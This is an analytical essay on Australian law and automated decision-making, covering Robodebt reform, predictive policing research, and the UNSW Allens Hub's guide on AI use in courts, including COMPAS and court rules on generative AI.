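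Her objection is strong when the main problem is what an agency is trying to do. If Parliament had legalised averaging in 2015, the department could have met every demand for openness and still taken money from people for fortnights in which they had earned nothing. AUSCL and the UNSW Allens Hub conceded this when they wrote that a transparent decision under an unjust law is still unjust. Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the department to seek outside legal advice in 2018. His *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* finds that reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

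But procedural safeguards did end Robodebt. The government conceded because people could take it to court, where it had to show a legal basis for the debts and had none. Such safeguards work when a scheme is unlawful and someone has the means to challenge it. They cannot settle whether the state should have a particular power at all, and on that question Zalnieriute's case for prohibitions is more convincing than the Hub's five criteria.

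### Predictive policing

Bennett Moses did her best-known work on policing with Janet Chan, a UNSW criminologist who was a member of the Hub and sat on its advisory board. Most of it predates the Hub. In *Using Big Data for Legal and Law Enforcement Decisions* (2014), they proposed judging big data tools on technical, social and normative grounds: whether a tool works, how people use it, and whether it is compatible with legal values. In *Making Sense of Big Data for Security* (2017), they drew on an Australian study of people working in security and concluded that these people's existing habits and outlook shaped what they expected the technology to do for them.

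Bennett Moses and Chan's main article on predictive policing, *Algorithmic Prediction in Policing*, appeared online in 2016, before the Hub began, and in a journal issue in 2018. Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where and when crimes are likely, and police then decide where to patrol. Bennett Moses and Chan reviewed the theories behind these tools and the existing evidence, but did not run their own trial.

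Bennett Moses and Chan found that crime forecasts assume that the data are accurate, that the future will resemble the past, that variables missing from the model don't matter, and that some information, such as location, matters more than the rest. The first assumption is easy to doubt. Suppose two suburbs each have 100 drug offences a month, but police patrol one of them twice as heavily and record 40 offences there against 20 in the other. The software counts twice as much crime in the first suburb and recommends more patrols there. Police then record even more offences there, which seems to confirm the forecast. Bennett Moses and Chan also noted that a map of risky places steers police towards sending officers there, even if another response would work better.

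Bennett Moses and Chan found that media reports of falling crime often had no independent study behind them, and they called for more rigorous trials. The results available at the time were mixed. The research organisation RAND evaluated an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no statistically significant fall in property crime. A trial in Los Angeles reported a fall of about 7 per cent, but its researchers included founders of the company that sold the software. These results gave Bennett Moses and Chan good grounds for saying that police were buying tools without enough evidence, but not for concluding that the tools could never work.

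Their third concern was accountability. An officer who follows a forecast to a street may be unable to say why the software chose it, and the police force may not know either if the supplier keeps its method secret. The right to reasons is not much help, because a patrol schedule affects everyone in a neighbourhood but no resident receives a decision they could request reasons for. Police would have to be accountable earlier, when they choose the software and decide how to test it. The Hub's demand that agencies refuse contracts that keep crucial elements of a system secret therefore suits policing well.

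Chan and Bennett Moses continued this research during the Hub's lifetime. The Hub's final annual report lists a 2023 article they wrote with two colleagues on Australian attitudes to government surveillance of social media, and another by Chan and Carrie Sanders on how to study AI in policing. Zalnieriute co-edited a Cambridge handbook on facial recognition, published in 2024.

### Federal reform since Robodebt

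The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on automated decisions. It first recommended that the government consider legislating for a consistent legal framework. Where agencies automate decisions, the Commission said, people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

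Much of this resembles what the Hub had asked for, but the Royal Commission received 1,099 submissions, and others made similar proposals. Researchers at Monash University also called for an oversight body, and the final report cites their work extensively, according to Monash University's *Monash Law submission cited in the Report of the Royal Commission*.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025 and published a summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), in August 2025. Research by Hub members reached the consultation when ACCAN, a communications consumer group, cited the 2019 article by Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams on automation and the rule of law. The Human Technology Institute (2025), where Santow is now a director, also argued for new law.

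The Senate committee on AI supported both recommendations in November 2024. The department had told the committee that nobody had yet comprehensively audited automated decisions across the federal government. In its chapter on the subject, the committee repeatedly quoted the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society but did not mention the Hub. The Centre is a national research network that is based at RMIT University in Melbourne and includes UNSW. Its links with the Hub seem to have been through individuals. Michael Richardson, a media scholar and Hub member, was an associate investigator at the Centre, and Bennett Moses co-edited a 2023 book on data with Kimberlee Weatherall, one of the Centre's chief investigators. The Hub named several centres and institutes as collaborators in its final annual report, but not the Centre.

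In its March 2026 response to the committee, the Australian Government said the framework was still in development. It will be technology-neutral, as the Hub wanted, so it should cover a system like Robodebt as well as one that uses AI. The government repeated that it had accepted both of the Royal Commission's recommendations. But the Commission had only asked it to "consider" reform, so accepting them committed it to little, and the response gives no plan for the monitoring body. In April, an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that nothing had changed. It described automated assessments in which a reviewer who disagrees with the outcome can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again.

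The Privacy Act's new duty to disclose substantially automated decisions in privacy policies, which starts on 10 December 2026, also applies to federal agencies. Under such a rule, the department behind Robodebt would have had to disclose that it used tax data to raise debts automatically, but not to show people how it had calculated their debts. To find that out, people would need a right to request meaningful information about a decision. The government agreed to such a right in 2023, and by March 2026 it was "considering" the proposal as part of its work on the framework.

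## AI in courts and legal practice

Courts hear challenges to automated government decisions, and they have also begun to use AI themselves. The Hub's main work on this subject is *AI Decision-Making and the Courts* (2022), a guide for judges, tribunal members and court administrators by Felicity Bell, Bennett Moses, Michael Legg, Jacob Silove and Monika Zalnieriute. It explains what AI can do in a courtroom and how a court might decide whether to use it. The Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration (AIJA), a research and training body that governments in Australia and New Zealand help to fund, published the guide. The institute's members include judges and court staff, so the guide could reach its intended readers directly.

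### How the guide works

The guide begins with the technology, from expert systems to machine learning, and then goes through the ways courts, lawyers and parties use it. Raftery (2023), writing for the National Center for State Courts in the United States, noted that these range from electronic filing and triage, which means sorting incoming cases, to sentencing. The guide then considers how such uses affect six values:

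- open justice, which lets the public see how courts decide
- accountability for decisions
- impartiality and equality before the law
- procedural fairness, which lets each side know and answer the case against it
- access to justice
- efficiency

In *Artificial intelligence*, Bennett Moses (2024) matched the guide's three parts to three questions: what AI can do, how well the available tools do it, and whether a court should use them. She thought people neglected the second question, although most practical problems come from a badly thought-out purpose or poor implementation.

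The guide gives courts questions to consider rather than a list of permitted and forbidden tools. They include what problem the AI solves, whether the law authorises its use, how the court will test it, and whether the people affected are vulnerable. The same transcription software might be harmless in a hearing about dates but dangerous in an appeal that depends on what a witness said. The questions suit an administrator who has months to choose a system, but are less useful to a judge who must decide immediately whether to paste a document into a chatbot.

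### A risk score, value by value

COMPAS is an American tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Technology Decisions' *AI is creeping into our courts. Should we be concerned?* (2022), a UNSW article about the guide, explains that it combines answers to 137 questions, some as vague as whether the person feels discouraged. In 2013 Paul Zilly was in court for stealing a lawnmower. The prosecution and his lawyers had agreed on a year in a county jail, followed by supervision. The judge saw his high COMPAS score, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years.

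COMPAS does badly on open justice because its code is secret, so nobody in the courtroom can see how the answers became a score. The secrecy also harms procedural fairness, because a defendant can correct a wrong answer about past arrests but cannot dispute how much weight the arrests carried. Accountability suffers too, since the judge is responsible for a sentence that rests partly on a company's undisclosed method. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores if the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The warnings do not specify how far a judge should discount the score.

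Whether the tool respects equality before the law depends on how equality is measured. The news organisation ProPublica examined about 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Bennett Moses called such tools biased "on some fairness metrics". Suppose, for example, that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. A tool flags 60 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, so it treats the groups alike on those two measures. It flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, and 200 in the second, 80 of them wrongly. That means it wrongly flags 40 per cent of the people in the first group who would not have reoffended, but only 10 per cent in the second. When reoffending rates differ,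 no imperfect tool can be equal on all three measures, so a court has to choose which kind of equality it wants.

The best argument for using a risk score is efficiency, since a score is quick to produce and might shorten bail hearings. A judge's hunch about who is dangerous is also hard to inspect, and may be less accurate. Bennett Moses objected that a score rates people by what others like them have done, using facts they cannot control, such as whether their parents separated. That objection would apply even to a published and accurate tool. COMPAS is easy to assess under the guide because it conflicts with most of the guide's values. A simple public score based only on age and past convictions would be harder to assess, and the guide does not weight its values.

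### The 2023 update

The December 2023 revision of the guide, a year after ChatGPT appeared, added material on generative AI and recent examples from other countries. It kept the original six-part structure, which was organised around the purposes for which courts use a tool. The Hub had argued that laws should take the same approach, and the guide's structure remained usable after a large change in technology within eighteen months of first publication.

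The revision also paired judicial independence with accountability. Chinese courts show why both are needed. According to Mondaq's *Guilty or not guilty*, software in those courts warns judges when a judgment departs from what a database predicts, and alerts their superiors. That makes judges more accountable to their superiors but less independent. Generative AI poses a milder threat to independence, since a judge who relies on a company's model for a first draft may absorb any slant the company built into it.

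### Could a machine be the judge?

According to the guide, leaving a judicial decision to AI would deny procedural fairness. Bennett Moses took up the wider question in October 2023, in a short comment for *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, a debate with Pagallo and Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore. Chesterman had argued that people whom the public can hold to account should keep the final exercise of discretion, however good the machines become. He also asked whether an exception might be made for using AI to regulate other AI.

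Bennett Moses replied that these are mostly separate issues. If a statute made carmakers liable only when their software failed to follow the road rules or keep proper logs, a program could decide cases by checking the logs. It could not do so if liability depended on whether somebody had behaved reasonably. In court, one AI system might monitor another, for example by checking a risk score for unfairness over time. This could reduce some problems with AI in courts, but she thought neither use addressed Chesterman's concern about preserving the values of the legal system.

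In the 2024 article, she gave her own reasons for keeping human judges. Even if same-day polls almost always matched election results, she wrote, nobody would want polls to replace elections, because the voters' act of deciding matters. Likewise, she argued, a system that predicts or imitates a judge's decision does not itself exercise judgment. She also argued that judges are less likely to be arbitrary because the law they apply binds them too, whereas a machine cannot experience prison or the loss of money as a person does.

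This last argument is more interesting because it would hold even if a machine wrote perfect judgments, but it is weaker than it seems. A judge who is an Australian citizen can decide whether to uphold a deportation order but will never face deportation from Australia. If judges must be exposed to the laws they apply, human judges already fail to meet that requirement in some cases.

In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), Bennett Moses added two practical concerns: judges who rely on AI drafts may lose the skill to question them, and a system that follows precedent would not have produced *Mabo*, the 1992 decision in which the High Court first recognised native title. The loss of skill seems the more serious problem, because trial judges must follow precedent anyway and human appeal judges could still change the law.

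### Advice to New Zealand's courts

On 14 October 2023, Bennett Moses and Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the UNSW AI Institute, commented on draft guidelines for generative AI in New Zealand's courts and tribunals. A group of judges and officials led by Justice Paul Radich had prepared the drafts. The judiciary issued the final versions for judges, lawyers and non-lawyers on 7 December. The table compares the UNSW Allens Hub and the institute's main suggestions with the final text for judges and lawyers.

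| Suggestion | Guidelines as issued |
|---|---|
| Warn that a chatbot may confirm a false answer when asked | Contain this warning |
| Allow for secure tools that run on a court's own servers | Mention them as a future possibility |
| Rename "ethical issues" as "bias and misinformation" | Keep "ethical issues" |
| Explain why work devices are better than personal ones | Still prefer work devices, without a reason |
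| Reconsider letting judges use AI without saying so | Require no disclosure by judges |
| Consider a transparency rule for lawyers | Require disclosure only if the court asks |

The warning about false confirmation probably came from the submission, though others may have suggested it too. The judges did not change their position on disclosure, the most important point. Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) justify this on the grounds that a judge who follows them, and above all checks for accuracy, has already dealt with the main risks. They also advise judges against using chatbots for legal analysis.

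Bennett Moses and Walsh had argued that copying a chatbot's text without acknowledgement might be plagiarism, although judges often adopt passages from the parties' submissions. The guide that Bennett Moses worked on gave stronger reasons for disclosing AI use. Open justice requires the public to be able to see how a court reached its decision, and a litigant cannot complain on appeal about a tool the court did not disclose. Checking the AI's output for accuracy does not address either concern. A duty to disclose every use would be excessive, because it would cover spelling corrections, but a judge who used AI to summarise the evidence should probably say so.

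Their prediction about technology held up better than some of the final text. They warned that the advice on confidential information would soon be out of date as private tools spread, and noted that models trained on legal material were already on sale.

### Lawyers' work and ethics

The Hub's FLIP Stream, funded by the Law Society of NSW, studied how AI would affect lawyers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Legal Profession* (2019), Legg and Bell argued that the lawyer of the future would likely be an "AI-enhanced lawyer", who uses AI tools and understands them well enough to know when they are wrong. This implies that lawyers need some technical training and that law firms cannot leave the checking to their software suppliers.

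In *The Ethical AI Lawyer* (2019), Justine Rogers and Bell asked what a lawyer needs in order to behave well, rather than searching the professional rules for gaps. They used a model by the psychologist James Rest, in which a person must notice that a situation raises an ethical issue, work out the right response, want to put it ahead of other interests, and have the skill and resolve to carry it out. Automation can interfere with each of these.

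Invented case citations, which became common only after Rogers and Bell wrote, fit their model well. A lawyer who takes a chatbot for a search engine doesn't notice any issue. Lawyers who know the risk may still skip the check because the filing is due in an hour, or feel less responsible for text they did not write. The rule against misleading a court covered all of this long before ChatGPT, so Courts of New Zealand created no new duty of accuracy for lawyers and reminded them of the existing one. If Rogers and Bell are right, such reminders help lawyers who are unaware of the risk but do little for those who already know it.

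People who cannot afford a lawyer benefit most from a chatbot's help but are least able to check it. In its advice to non-lawyers, Courts of New Zealand (2023) accepted that a chatbot may help them find relevant law and organise their facts, but warned that its answers may be wrong. Mistakes also shift work onto the courts, so a tool that improves one person's access to justice can slow other people's cases. The Law Society of Western Australia's *Court information* lists a report that the chief justice of the High Court described judges as "human filters" for AI material.

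### What Australian courts allow

Australian courts have mostly issued rules rather than questions like those in the guide. The refined version of the New South Wales Supreme Court's practice note on generative AI took effect on 3 February 2025. It bars lawyers and parties from using the technology to generate the content of affidavits and witness statements, and requires the court's permission to use it in drafting an expert report. They may use it for written submissions if the author verifies the citations. Mimi Zou, a head of school at UNSW Law & Justice, welcomed the clarity, according to LSJ's *NSW Supreme Court’s Gen AI practice note sparks debate*. The state also amended its civil procedure rules in 2025 to deal with AI in evidence, submissions and expert reports.

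Victoria's Supreme Court was initially more permissive. Its 2024 guidelines said that parties and lawyers should tell each other when AI had assisted them, and encouraged people without lawyers to disclose their use of it in court documents. The guidelines urged particular caution with witness evidence, which had to reflect the witness's own knowledge and words, but did not ban the use of AI to draft it. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's 2024 paper *Developing guidelines for the use of AI in Victoria’s courts and tribunals*, Queensland's guidelines for non-lawyers did not require disclosure.

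The guide's value of procedural fairness supports the New South Wales ban on AI in witness evidence, because cross-examination is meant to test what a witness remembers, and a fluent statement from a chatbot can hide how little that is. But access to justice, another of the guide's values, supports Victoria's approach, since a witness with poor English may give a clearer account with help. The Hub's test for technology-specific law also favours Victoria's approach. Solicitors have always polished their witnesses' statements, so the harm doesn't depend on AI, and a rule requiring the witness's own words covers solicitors as well as chatbots. The ban is easier to understand, but a court will often be unable to tell whether someone broke it.

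The Supreme Court of Victoria has since replaced its early position on judges' use of AI with fuller rules. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that judges must not use generative AI to make decisions. They and their staff may use court-approved tools to find documents, prepare summaries and chronologies, help with legal research and proofread, but must still read or listen to the evidence themselves. Summaries are the hardest of these uses to police, because a judge who reads the summary first may notice less of what it left out.

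These rules responded in part to a review by the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The commission's final report sets out eight principles in *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals*, and the commission says it drew the draft versions partly from the judicial values in the guide. Six of the eight correspond to the guide's six values, and one pairs accountability with independence, as the 2023 edition did. The commission added one principle on privacy and data security and another on human oversight. It also discussed the guide in its chapter on *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, where it noted that the Supreme Court's 2024 guidelines had referred to the guide.

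The traceable link in New South Wales is to later UNSW work. When Chief Justice Andrew Bell announced a review of the practice note in November 2025, the Supreme Court of NSW's *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (2025) referred to a recent study of generative AI and the law by UNSW's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession. Researchers from that centre and the law faculty also made a submission to the Victorian inquiry in January 2025, after the Hub closed.
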